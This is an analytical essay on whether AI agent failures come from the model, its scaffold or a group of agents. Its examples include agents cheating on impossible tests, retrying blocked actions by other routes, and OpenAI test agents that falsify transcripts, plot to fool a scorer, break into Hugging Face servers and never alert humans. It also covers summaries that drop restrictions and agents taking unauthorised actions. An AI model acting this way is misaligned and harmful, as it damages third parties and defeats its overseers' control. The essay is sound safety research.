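Retries had a smaller effect in *ImpossibleBench* than the exit did. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the share of ordinary tasks solved from 80% to 83%, and the rate of cheating on the contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. If each submission carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, an agent with ten submissions would cheat about 98% of the time. Agents that cheat seem mostly to do so by their first submission, so the formula with constant probabilities would greatly overstate how much more submissions increase the risk of this sort of failure.

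Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that were easier in their original form, which does not fit a simple account in which repeated failure drives agents to cheat. They suggest that even an agent looking only for a shortcut needs a long time to understand a hard task. By contrast, Bouke cites work in which research agents attempted shortcuts increasingly often over successive rounds of feedback.

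An agent can also retry after a blocked action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a feature called auto mode checks each proposed action, refuses those that look dangerous and gives the model the reason, and the run continues. After three refusals in a row, the software prompts the user for instructions. Anthropic tested this feature on the transcripts of its incidents and found it would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the unreleased research model's.

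Anthropic also restarted some runs from the points where auto mode would have blocked an action. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by a slightly different route, and auto mode blocked it again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company and went on gathering information. These limited tests suggest that how risky another attempt is after a block depends on the model. Anthropic's newer monitors for training and evaluation depend less on how the model responds to a block, because they halt the whole run when the model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

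Reasoning effort, the setting for how long a model thinks before it acts, works somewhat like a budget within each attempt. The default usually comes from the product around the model. For example, Anthropic set it to high when it released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Bouke reads a chart in OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion as showing that almost no agents used the unauthorised message board at the three lowest of seven effort settings, while about 7% did at the highest.

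A separate study found no unauthorised tool call in 840 runs at either low or maximum effort. Bouke thinks the two results are compatible. The tasks in that study were possible, so the agents had less reason to go out of scope, and its harness blocked the forbidden tools, so no violation could succeed. The agents still probed the rules more often at maximum effort. A default that makes a product better at its work may therefore also make its agents probe the rules more often, with the weights unchanged.

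### Restarts, memory and shortened histories

An automatic restart can undo a safe stop. Claude Code has a command that makes the agent resume work at scheduled times. According to Anthropic's change log, pressing the escape key "now cancels pending wakeups". The wording implies that previously a user could press the key and the agent would still resume work at the next wakeup. If so, the timer caused the agent to resume, and the same thing would have happened with a different model.

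Restarts also raise the risk of escape. Suppose a scaffold restarts the invented agent after every safe stop and gives each new run another 50 attempts. About 62% of runs end in a safe stop, so the probability of an eventual escape rises from 12% to about 32%, even though every run that tried to stop did stop.

If the new run also receives the previous run's notes, it may repeat that run's mistakes as well as build on its progress. Mythos 5 was quicker to recognise that systems were real when it saw the evidence without the incident's earlier history. Anthropic found a similar effect in a monitor that reads transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, where the model insisted that everything was a simulation, and about 50% when it could not.

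In another test, Anthropic had newer models continue the older models' transcripts from just before a harmful step. Claude Opus 5 declined to continue the Mythos 5 transcript in every sample, but almost never declined to continue the research model's. The two situations differed in more than their histories, and each sample covered only one turn. None of these experiments used a product's memory feature, but they do show that the same weights can respond very differently to inherited text, which a memory feature also supplies.

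Runs can leave traces that other runs find, even without a memory feature. During its attack on the real company, Opus 4.7 came across user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created. If so, the company's user list kept a record of those runs after they ended, though nobody designed it as a memory.

Shortening an agent's history can remove the limits it was supposed to obey. In *The Missing Boundary*, a factorial study that Bouke summarises, agents lost control in 87% of runs when the shortened history left out the limits on their authority. This can happen without any change to the model's weights. An agent may have avoided a folder only because its instructions said to, and without that instruction, opening the folder is an ordinary step in the task.

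The cause of the omission depends on how the shortening works. If the scaffold deletes the oldest text by a fixed rule, it will drop an early limit whichever model it runs. If the model writes the summary, the omission is part of its output, and a better model might have kept the limit. An operator doesn't need to determine the cause if they restore the limits after each shortening or enforce them with a barrier that doesn't depend on the prompt.

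### Does the scaffold only reveal the model?

Someone who prefers the model as the unit of analysis can reply that a scaffold only reveals what the model would do anyway, since a loop cannot break into a computer by itself. If a model would never attempt anything out of scope, then a is zero, e is zero, and no number of retries will produce an escape. On this view, the broken abort command gave Opus 4.6 more time, but the model was responsible for how it used it. Anthropic accepts much of this, writing that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

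Differences between models give the objection some support. According to Bouke, Google's Gemini broke into real systems three times in Irregular's tests and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real. Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was real but continued.

But saying that the scaffold "reveals" a failure implies that the failure was bound to happen, which is often untrue. The invented agent has a 1% chance of escape per attempt under either scaffold, and one could reasonably attribute that figure to the model in its context. The scaffold accounts for the entire difference between escaping in 12% of runs and in 26%. In the Opus 4.6 case, the scaffold also hid the model's inclination to give up an impossible task by preventing that inclination from having any effect.

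The objection fails altogether for some restarts, because the model may have no disposition to reveal. In case B, the crash-recovery program restarted the work without passing on the order to stop, so the model in the new run never received the order and could not have disobeyed it.

Improving the weights so that the model checks whether it should be running, as a defender of the model-level view might suggest, would help only if the notes mentioned the order or the model had some way to ask.

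This suggests sorting the cases by whether a well-behaved model could have avoided the failure, given the same text and tools. In case B it could not, so the failure is due to the scaffold alone. The same is often true when a restriction is lost as the context is shortened. If no sign remains that an address is forbidden, an agent can breach containment by sending a report there as part of its ordinary work. But if the address was obviously suspicious, a careful model might have asked first, so the model shares the fault. Stale notes could similarly lead a new run to pursue a goal that its present operator never set, even if the model has no tendency to invent goals.

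By this test, the Opus 4.6 break-in was a joint failure. The scaffold kept the run going, but a well-behaved model would not have attacked another organisation's machine while it waited. The cheating in *ImpossibleBench* was also a joint failure, since an agent could have kept submitting honest solutions until its turns ran out.

The effects of the model and the scaffold cannot always be separated, because training may fit a model's habits to a particular kind of scaffold. Zhong and colleagues ran the SWE-bench tasks with a simple command loop and with a fuller scaffold that had an editor and other tools. The fuller scaffold improved performance on the ordinary tasks but also increased cheating on the impossible ones. The researchers suspect that developers mostly train these models in scaffolds with tools, which makes the models more inclined to cheat in similar scaffolds. If so, the tools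 trigger a habit the model learned in training, and a model trained differently might not respond the same way. An operator who changes the model inside a tested scaffold would then need to test the new combination.

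## When does a failure belong to a group of agents rather than to its members?

In case C, four runs together sent customer records to a stranger. No single run was at fault, so the failure could only belong to the group. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was less clear-cut, because a reviewer could have faulted almost any of the hundreds of agents involved on its own transcript. The group can still be the right unit if the runs' influence on one another explains something that their separate tendencies do not, such as how many joined or how far they got. The claim that the group itself had a goal is stronger and needs other evidence.

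### The events of 8–13 July

Two reports published on 26 August reconstruct what happened. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a security test. Each task gives an agent software with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a short piece of secret data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs, some with budgets large enough to last for days. Each run had its own sandbox, and OpenAI did not intend the runs to affect each other. But they all fetched software packages from the same internal store, which did not isolate its users from one another.

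On the evening of 8 July, a run that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the store. Other runs found it and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the ideas they shared were about cheating. Within hours, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead they spent days on ways to fool the check they imagined, trying to replace the target software with an easier version, falsify their transcripts and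 tamper with the scorer.

This search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents hoped that the company's servers held records of other test runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private files. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds stopped their other work to join in. That afternoon agents began to run their own commands on the company's servers. According to OpenAI, they went from controlling one part of one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

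About 700 agents took part in the attack. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the runs on the board stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Work that depended on other runs

When a run ends, what it has learned is normally lost. On 9 July, however, the run that had started the board passed its notes to a new run with the same task and a much larger budget. The new run became a leading coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. METR sampled 30 runs at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents, not this coordinator, organised the attack on Hugging Face.

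The agents also developed rules for working together. They could own shared files, send a HOLD message to ask others to wait, or use a VETO to block a plan. In one case, a team had stored a doctored copy of target software in a location where only one agent, the owner, was allowed to write. The copy disappeared and the owner did not answer. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule. It checked how long a stand-in had previously waited, announced a countdown, received no veto and put the file back. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and took over again.

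The clearest evidence for a group-level description comes from experiments that no agent could have done alone. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so the agent never sees what the scorer does next. Some agents therefore left scripts that would post information about the scorer to the message board after their runs ended. The coordinator assigned other agents to recruit volunteers for this work. A dozen or more agents offered to help with one attempt, which revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. More retries would not have given a lone agent this information, because it became available only after the agent's run had ended.

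METR judged that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached several of the board's milestones, even if it had run for a very long time. These included the information about the scorer, the doctored targets and a set of tools for falsifying parts of a transcript. The judgement is less secure for the last two, since they may only have needed more work than one run had time for. METR said it would need further experiments to know how hard the milestones were. It also found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

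### Runs that risked their own task

Much of this research relied on volunteers. One agent agreed to try something that might permanently crash its own run, announced the test and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it. On the evening of 9 July, seven runs stopped within five minutes, more than in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours. Another agent had noticed volunteers falling silent during a risky experiment and told the rest to stop, but METR did not confirm that the experiment had ended those seven runs.

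Many of the volunteers believed they had little to lose, so the risks they took may not show loyalty to a group. Some had almost used up their budgets. Others had already seen the flag for their task and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. One recruiter reminded a reluctant volunteer that it had no score left to lose and that the result could save hundreds. An agent with a very large remaining budget thought much the same of itself: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By contrast, the agent that first proposed leaving scripts behind removed its own script minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its score was too high.

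These agents were still weighing their own scores. That explains why the agents that made sacrifices had little to lose, but not why they made them, since a run with nothing left to gain could just as well have stopped. Perhaps the model tends to help other agents when it gives up little by doing so. METR raises another possibility, that agents took requests on the board as instructions. One agent wrote, "We should obey collective." If it was only following instructions, an ordinary prompt from a user might have had the same effect, and the group matters mainly as the source of the text.

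### Private scores and common interests

Every run had its own reason to attack Hugging Face, which was to pass its test. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 runs that joined the attack during the hour when the most runs joined. The agents labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 in helping peers or the collective. A run could have more than one label, and METR had no time to check the labels closely.

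The two most common motives suggest different units of analysis. The solution to a task helps only the runs that have that task, whereas a way to fool the scorer would help them all. OpenAI describes the intrusion as an attempt to find or steal solutions, which suggests that hundreds of runs shared tools while each looked for its own answer. METR concludes that information about the scorer mattered more, classifying it as the main motive for about 60% of the runs, against roughly 30% for solutions and transcripts. That looks more like joint research. But METR also found the two motives hard to tell apart, and an agent trying to understand the scorer was also trying to pass its own test. There is therefore good evidence that the runs had a common interest, but weaker evidence that they had a goal as a group.

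METR did not notice any agents using the others' discoveries while contributing nothing, which agents seeking only their own advantage might be expected to do. Explicit trades were also rare. Agents often joined an existing line of work without much thought about whether it would help their own task.

The agents often failed to coordinate. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another asked everyone to leave certain files alone, then found that somebody had overwritten them. On 13 July an agent posted under another's name by mistake. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

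OpenAI writes that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". That may fairly describe the break-in, but the agents never found the general cheat they were looking for, and the data from Hugging Face gave them little help with the scorer. They already had flags that would probably have passed, but the run that started the board had told its successor that the scorer was strict, and agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task. In this respect the group did worse than a single run that found the flag and tried it.

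These blunders are evidence against describing the group as a single well-run agent. They don't show that the group had no effect, since human organisations make similar ones.

The one clear refusal in METR's account is better evidence for looking at individual members. An agent noticed the uploads to Hugging Face, recognised that they were malicious and decided not to take part. A well-behaved run could therefore have avoided the failure even when it could see the board. By the test applied earlier to scaffolds, the members share the fault, unlike in case C. But refusals were very rare, and some agents treated the conduct of the others as a reason to continue. This influence is visible in a single transcript, in which an agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

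The sudden end of so many runs on 12 July is harder to interpret. All eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important organisers of the attack had gone by early that morning, and activity on the board fell sharply, as one would expect if the attack were only the sum of its members' efforts. Yet on 13 July a different agent was coordinating a renewed effort to break into OpenAI's software store, and a later set of runs found the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. The board preserved methods and roles after the runs that created them had ended, but there still had to be enough live runs to use them.

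### The model, the tasks and the software

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Part of that training happened while agents were using an earlier message board in the same store.

After the incident, OpenAI's researchers examined the model's written reasoning from one of its training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing off-limits data, had risen sharply. The researchers think the habit developed from training with an official collaboration tool, which taught the models that working together is beneficial. In some training runs, an agent left notes for itself in shared infrastructure. Another agent found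 them, inferred that it was not alone and began using the same place to communicate.

The tendency to form groups may therefore be in the model's weights. If so, message boards should appear wherever the model has a shared place to write, and in July they did. OpenAI erased an earlier board when it rebuilt the store on 6 July, and agents had a new one two days later. Some hours after that, a run that had no information about any other board started the main one.

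A tendency in the weights would explain why the agents formed a group, but not why the group turned to Hugging Face on 11 July. That depended on what one agent had found and which others read about it. Agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were also drawn in. One reproduced an attack on a Hugging Face server, and another used a credential from the board to read protected data. This is weak evidence that the group's influence extends to models in general, because OpenAI also trains its other frontier models to collaborate. Neither report gives the number of Sol runs launched, so the rates at which the two models joined can't be compared.

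Impossible tasks provide another explanation. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and in OpenAI's tests no model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Bouke turns such figures into an incidence ratio, which compares how common something is in two groups. If agents discussed D tasks in all, then 0.93D of them came from the 198 unsolved tasks and 0.07D from the other 700. The ratio is

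(0.93D/198) ÷ (0.07D/700) ≈ 47,

and D cancels out. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. Since 93% is a rounded figure, the exact ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51.

This ratio compares tasks rather than runs. OpenAI may have launched more runs on some tasks than on others, so an agent with an unsolved task was not necessarily 47 times as likely to join the board. An unsolved task may also be very hard rather than impossible. Hard tasks keep agents working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to end up on the board. Still, a ratio this large makes it hard to explain the board by the model's sociability alone. Most of the agents that used the board had apparently failed to find a legitimate solution first.

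An impossible task affects each run separately, and it would have led many runs to look for a way to cheat even without a board. But the task could not have been the source of credentials that another run had found, or of the information that hundreds of others were already using them.

The software around the model also made a difference. For these tests, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity and used simpler system prompts than in its products. After the incident, it measured how often a model compromised infrastructure outside the scope of its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments with the scaffold and system prompt that OpenAI uses for Codex, the rate fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. The scaffold and prompt changed together, so the drop can't be attributed to either one alone. OpenAI does not say whether the agents in these experiments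 could communicate, so the result does not show how a group would have behaved with the Codex scaffold and prompt.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led other agents away from their goals. The tasks belong to the environment, the persistence to the model and the messages to the group. All three may have been necessary, in which case the attack, like the Opus 4.6 break-in, had no single cause.

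### What isolated runs would have done

More runs produce more failures even if they never communicate. Let F be the probability that one run escapes within its budget. If N runs are independent of one another, the probability that at least one escapes is

1 − (1 − F)^N.

Suppose, for illustration, that each run independently has a one in a thousand chance of escaping. With 1,200 runs, the probability of at least one escape is about 70%, and the expected number is 1.2. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and 1,200 counts only those that found the board. With 20,000 runs and the same chance per run, at least one escape is practically certain. A single escape during a large test is therefore not evidence that the agents acted as a group.

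The formula assumes that runs are independent, but copies of one model are not. They share weights and receive similar prompts, and in July they also shared a software store, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead others. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a test contains a trap for this model. If it does, each run has a 10% chance of falling into the trap and escaping; otherwise no run escapes. Any given run still has a one in a thousand chance of escaping, but the chance of at least one escape among 1,200 runs falls from 70% to about 1%, and if any runs escape, around 120 do.

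Bouke gives limits on the probability of at least one escape when nobody knows how the runs depend on one another. It is at least F, the probability that a single run escapes, and at most NF, where N is the number of runs, or 100% if NF exceeds one. In the invented example, the probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

Copies of one model can therefore fail in large numbers without communicating, so the number of attackers, 700, does not by itself show that the group mattered. In July, copies made some of the same discoveries separately. Two agents invented personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, apparently without copying each other. At least three agents seem to have falsified the results of their own tool calls before another agent published the first method that spread.

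The attack on Hugging Face followed a different pattern. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved before one of them confirmed that it could read files on the company's server. The share then rose to over 90% within hours, as agents used methods and credentials that others had posted. If correlated copies had broken in separately, we would expect many of them to have found their own credentials and ways in. METR instead traced the main steps to a few agents and the messages in which they announced those steps. Communication therefore explains the speed and size of the attack much better than shared weights do.

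Bouke treats it as an open question whether N agents that pool their findings behave like one agent with N times as many attempts, because sharing can also change what happens on each attempt. It probably did in July, when posted credentials made out-of-scope attempts more likely to succeed and the example of others gave agents a reason not to stop. A proper test would compare runs with and without communication, using the same total number of attempts for each set. Nobody has published such a comparison for the July runs. METR's transcripts come from agents that used the board, so they do not show how often agents that did not use it attacked outside systems on their own.

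### Was the group itself an agent?

The evidence so far supports the causal claim that the runs' influence on one another made the attack larger and faster. Whether the group was itself an agent is also a philosophical question. Christian List and Philip Pettit offer an influential answer in *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, an agent represents how things are and has motivations that specify how things should be. It can also process these representations and motivations, and act on them to change its surroundings when those don't match its motivations. A group can meet these conditions if it is organised so that its members' attitudes and actions produce reasonably consistent group attitudes.

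A group can contradict itself even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose three agents vote on whether a task is impossible, whether to abandon any task that is impossible, and whether to abandon this one. The first agent says yes to all three. The second thinks the task is impossible but would not abandon it for that reason. The third would abandon an impossible task but thinks this one can be done. Each agent is consistent, but by two votes to one they decide that the task is impossible, that impossible tasks should be abandoned, and that this one should not be. A group agent needs some procedure that prevents or repairs such contradictions, and the group's resulting view may differ from what most members think on a particular point.

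A belief in a strict scorer spread among the agents in July. It passed from run to run in notes and warnings, and outlasted some of the runs that had spread it. But the agents that acted on this belief each held it, so their behaviour can be explained without attributing a belief to the group. Most of their motives can also be attributed to individual agents. The coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test's target software. Others wanted the scorer's code or old transcripts, and many had only a vague hope of finding something useful. These aims overlapped enough for the agents to work together, but no procedure combined them into a single aim.

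Some smaller teams came closer to meeting the conditions. The stand-in that replaced the missing file followed its team's rule and precedent even though it could have acted at once. In another case, an agent found it could send email from a compromised system and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It put the idea to the board and asked for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed it as social engineering, and the first dropped the plan. The procedure determined the outcome, which went against the first agent's proposal. But one other agent's objection was enough, so this was hardly a decision by the whole board.

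Nothing comparable governed the attack as a whole. Agents could assign work and veto particular steps, but they had no settled way of deciding whether to attack Hugging Face or when to stop. Only 25 of the 100 runs in METR's sample joined because of an assignment or a division of labour. OpenAI's phrase "automated agent collective acting offensively" is useful to people defending a network, who have to plan for attackers that pool what they find, but it does not imply that the collective had formed an intention. By List and Pettit's conditions, a few teams may have been group agents for some hours, but the 700 attackers as a whole were more like a crowd with common interests, shared tools and several organisers.

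A failure can thus belong to a group in the causal sense even when the group is not an agent. Case C is an even clearer example, because its four runs had no common aim and each had no information about what the others were doing.

### Protecting other agents

A group would be much harder to control if its members kept one another running. Neither report on the July incident describes agents doing this. The recruiters instead urged other agents to risk or end their own runs for the sake of information. One agent received permission for an experiment on condition that it accept "permadeath". The agents did try to preserve their notes, files and discoveries.

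The agents failed to report one another. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. Some thought that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it, though they did not look for one. One agent noticed an exposed private key and called for urgent containment, but it posted the warning on the message board rather than alerting a human. Staying silent allows other runs to continue, but it is not evidence that the agents wanted to protect them, because an agent that considers reporting outside its task might also say nothing about a malfunctioning program.

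To test whether models protect their peers, an experiment would have to give a model the chance to prevent another model's shutdown. Researchers would need to compare its response with how it responds when an ordinary program is shut down, and make sure it did not need the other model for its own task. Otherwise, the model might interfere only to finish its work, the explanation that fits much of the evidence on models' resistance to their own shutdown. If a single run protected another model even under these controls, that would still be evidence about the weights, since only one run had acted.

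The failure would belong to a group if an order to stop any one of several runs failed because the others protected it. Tests of one agent at a time could miss this, because each agent might allow its own shutdown in a test like Palisade's even though the operator could not stop the group.

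## Which experiments and records can separate the parts?

A test of a whole group could reveal that its members protect one another, but it would not show whether to retrain the model, rewrite the scaffold or block messages between the agents. To find that out, an investigator has to change one part, keep the others fixed and compare how often the agents fail. Researchers can do this freely in a simulation. After a real incident, they can do it only if someone recorded the conditions and the same model is still available to run.

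### Changing one part at a time

Researchers test the effect of the weights by running different models in the same scaffold, with the same prompts, tools, budget and environment. If one model breaks a rule and the others follow it, the weights make a difference in that scaffold, though perhaps not in another. If every model breaks it, as in the blackmail tests, researchers can't separate the effect of the surroundings from that of habits the models share. The comparison may also be unfair if developers train their models in particular kinds of scaffold, as Zhong and colleagues suspected, because the shared scaffold could be closer to one model's training than to another's.

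To test the scaffold, researchers keep the weights and change one piece of software, such as the stop command or the retry limit. If failures drop, that piece matters for this model, but the model may still attempt to break the rule. Bouke cites a study of tool access in which agents violated their rules in up to 85% of runs with tools and in none when they could only write text, which made the forbidden actions impossible. In the same study, one model attempted forbidden actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%, so counting only completed violations would have missed half of the runs with an attempt.

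Changes to a scaffold tend to come with changes to the prompt, as they did in *ImpossibleBench* and in OpenAI's Codex experiments. To separate the effects of the two changes, researchers need four versions of the test: one with neither change, one with only the scaffold change, one with only the prompt change, and one with both.

Comparisons are useful even when only the wording changes. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, altered situations in which models had misbehaved to see how their behaviour changed. Stronger incentives led to more unsanctioned behaviour on average, which suggests that the models were acting strategically, but clarifying or modifying the instructions had about as much influence. The institute concluded that the earlier misbehaviour was partly genuine misalignment in those situations. Varying only the incentives would not have shown how much of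 the behaviour depended on wording.

Researchers can test the influence of other agents by comparing runs with and without a communication channel between the agents. Bouke proposes a version in which both sets of runs have the same total number of attempts and one agent's escape does not end the other runs. If fewer agents escape without the channel, communication contributed to the escapes, though this would not show that the group had an aim of its own. If the escape rate stays the same, communication probably added little.

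A test that cuts off communication between agents has to leave everything else unchanged. In July, the message board was inside the store the agents installed software from, so switching off the store would also have removed tools they needed for their tasks. A fairer test would give each run its own copy of the store. Researchers could then restore part of the channel by showing an isolated run the messages from the original board without letting it reply. If the run joined the attack, reading the messages was enough. The ability to exchange messages mattered if runs attacked only when they could also reply and divide up the work.

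### The Missing Boundary

Few experiments have varied the scaffold and the environment independently while also comparing models. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did so in 1,800 simulated runs, with five models and 16 kinds of work, such as sorting email, issuing refunds and managing databases. All the models used the same scaffold, and every task could be finished in a permitted way, even if only by reporting a problem and waiting.

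The researchers varied three factors. They added pressure by making the task urgent, for example with a release that was about to go out. They removed the restriction by having the scaffold replace the agent's history partway through with a summary that kept the goal and progress but left out what the agent was not allowed to do. They created opportunity by giving the agent, late in the task, a working tool for an action it had no authority to take. A run counted as a loss of control only if an unauthorised action took effect, not if the agent merely considered one or tried it and was blocked.

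The main experiment used six kinds of task. Each model did each task five times under each of the eight combinations of factors, for a total of 1,200 runs. The loss-of-control rates below are averaged over the two levels of pressure, with 300 runs in each cell.

| | No opportunity | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction still visible | 0% | 9.33% |
| Restriction left out of the summary | 0% | 55% |

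The two zeros don't show how often agents would have attempted an unauthorised effect. The agents in those cells had no tool that could produce one, so no run could meet the definition of a loss of control. In Bouke's terms, the boundary yield was zero. The environment separately recorded runs in which the agent skipped a required check, confirmation or wait. This happened in 30.6% of the 1,200 runs, while 16.1% ended in a loss of control. Ying and colleagues explain that many of the skipped steps did no damage because the agent had no dangerous tool.

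Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49.3% to 60.7% when the agent had the dangerous tool and no longer had the restriction. Four of the models did worse under pressure, and MiniMax M2.7 did slightly better.

The researchers then tested the worst combination, with all three factors present, on ten new kinds of work. Agents lost control in 62% of 250 runs. In another 250 runs, agents had the same tasks, pressure and tools but could still see the restriction, and none lost control. This scaffold comparison changed only the agent's view of its instructions, so it is good evidence that the missing restriction caused the failures in those ten kinds of work.

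In a final experiment, Ying and colleagues tested whether shortening the history was harmful in itself. In 100 new runs, the scaffold shortened the history but kept the restriction in the summary, and again no agent lost control. The comparison figure, 87%, comes from earlier runs in which the summary left the restriction out. It is higher than the earlier 62% because they reused only the runs from the four tasks, out of ten, with the highest rates.

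One of the four tasks concerned a failed software release. The operator told the agent to plan a rollback to the previous version but not carry it out, and to wait for the person in charge if a preliminary check failed. The check failed. The summarized history then gave the objective as recovering the service and mentioned that a direct rollback was available. One model, HY4, carried out the rollback. When the summary also included the operator's restriction, HY4 asked the person in charge for permission.

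The summary in this example left out a restriction and also enlarged the goal. The operator had asked for a plan, but the summary described the task as recovering the service. In a content-moderation task, "prepare an enforcement recommendation" similarly became an order to contain a campaign of abuse. Restoring the restriction was enough to prevent the violations, but the enlarged goal may have caused some of the harm, and a summary could state the goal correctly without listing any prohibitions.

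The experiment also can't show how often real products lose restrictions this way, because the researchers designed the faulty summaries to omit them. The 55% and 62% rates are for agents whose scaffold has already failed.

The models still behaved differently when given the faulty summary. In the ten new tasks, the rate ranged from 30% for HY4 to 92% for MiniMax. In the moderation task, HY4 received the faulty summary and still asked the policy lead to approve the suspensions, while DeepSeek V4 Flash suspended five accounts. A well-behaved model could therefore have avoided at least some of these failures. By the test applied earlier to scaffolds, the model shares the fault for them.

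### One task behind the 9.33%

The published totals imply that agents broke a restriction they could still see in only one of the six original tasks. In that task, the agent had to recover a missing file using only its own group's resources, and report the task as blocked if the documented checks did not work. Agents lost control in 78 of the task's 200 runs. Only 50 of the 200 runs combined the dangerous tool with a missing restriction, so at least 28 of the violations must have happened while the restriction was visible. There were exactly 28 such violations across all six tasks, so none came from the other five.

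The same subtraction works for each model. Every model did the missing-file task ten times with the dangerous tool and the restriction present. GPT-5.6 Luna violated the restriction in eight of ten runs, DeepSeek and MiniMax violated it in all ten, and HY4 and GLM-5.3 Flash never did. Without the restriction, all five models did what it would have prohibited in every run.

The choice of comparison would thus have determined which part seemed responsible. Researchers who swapped the models after the restriction had disappeared would have found no difference and blamed the scaffold. With the restriction in place, the same swap would have shown a difference of up to 100 percentage points, and they would have blamed the model. Both findings would be correct for the conditions tested.

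These figures come from only ten runs per model on a single task, so they don't show how the models behave in general. They do contradict a remark in the study that "constraint loss is necessary" for a loss of control, since it was not necessary for three of the five models in this task.

### Why the causes have no fixed shares

How much of the 55% failure rate we attribute to the missing restriction, which the scaffold caused, and how much to the dangerous tool, which the environment supplied, depends on which change we make first. If we add the tool first, the rate rises from 0% to 9.33%, and removing the restriction then adds 45.67 percentage points. If we remove the restriction first, the rate stays at 0%, and adding the tool then adds all 55 points.

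Working backwards from the failures does not separate the effect of adding the tool from the effect of removing the restriction. Taking away the tool would prevent all 55 points of failures, and restoring the restriction would prevent 45.67. These figures add up to more than 55 because either repair would prevent many of the same failures.

The Shapley rule, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation, settles the matter by averaging over the possible orders. Ying and colleagues do not apply it, but their four rates are enough for the calculation:

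tool: (9.33 + 55) ÷ 2 ≈ 32.2 points

missing restriction: (45.67 + 0) ÷ 2 ≈ 22.8 points.

These shares add up to 55 and equal the average effects that Ying and colleagues report for each factor. They match because, with two factors and equal numbers of runs in each cell, both calculations use the same comparisons.

The result is less definite than it looks, because the shares change a great deal when we apply the rule separately to the missing-file task and to the other five.

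| Tasks | Loss of control with tool only | With tool and missing restriction | Tool's share | Restriction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 9.3% | 55% | 32.2 points | 22.8 points |
| Missing file | 56% | 100% | 78 points | 22 points |
| Other five | 0% | 46% | 23 points | 23 points |

In the other five tasks, a failure needed both causes, so the rule splits it equally between them. The tool's larger share across all six tasks comes entirely from the missing-file task. A different set of tasks would have produced different shares for the same models and scaffold.

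The rule also depends on which factors are on the list. Adding pressure as a third factor would give it a share and change the other shares. The rule also gives every order equal weight, which is a convention about fairness that no experiment could confirm. An operator who wants to prevent failures instead needs to know what each repair would achieve and what drawbacks it would have. Taking away the rollback tool would prevent every unauthorised rollback, but also the authorised ones. Keeping the restriction in the summary would add a few lines of text.

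### Finding the decisive error in a log

Experiments of this kind need hundreds of runs, but after a failure involving several agents, a developer often has a single long log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could read such a log and identify the agent and step responsible for the failure. Their dataset, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, with the responsible agent and step marked by human annotators.

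The annotators were looking for the decisive error, which is the earliest step that, if replaced with a correct one, would have turned the failure into a success.

The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Later methods have improved on this, partly by having the model reason about what would have happened if a step had been different. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), West and colleagues had a model infer the hidden cause of a failure, propose a correction and predict the result. This method found the right step in 47% of logs from automatically built systems and 29% of logs from hand-built ones. *AgenTracer* (2025) produces its training data by replaying failed runs with corrected steps, which tests whether a step was decisive instead of inferring it from the log.

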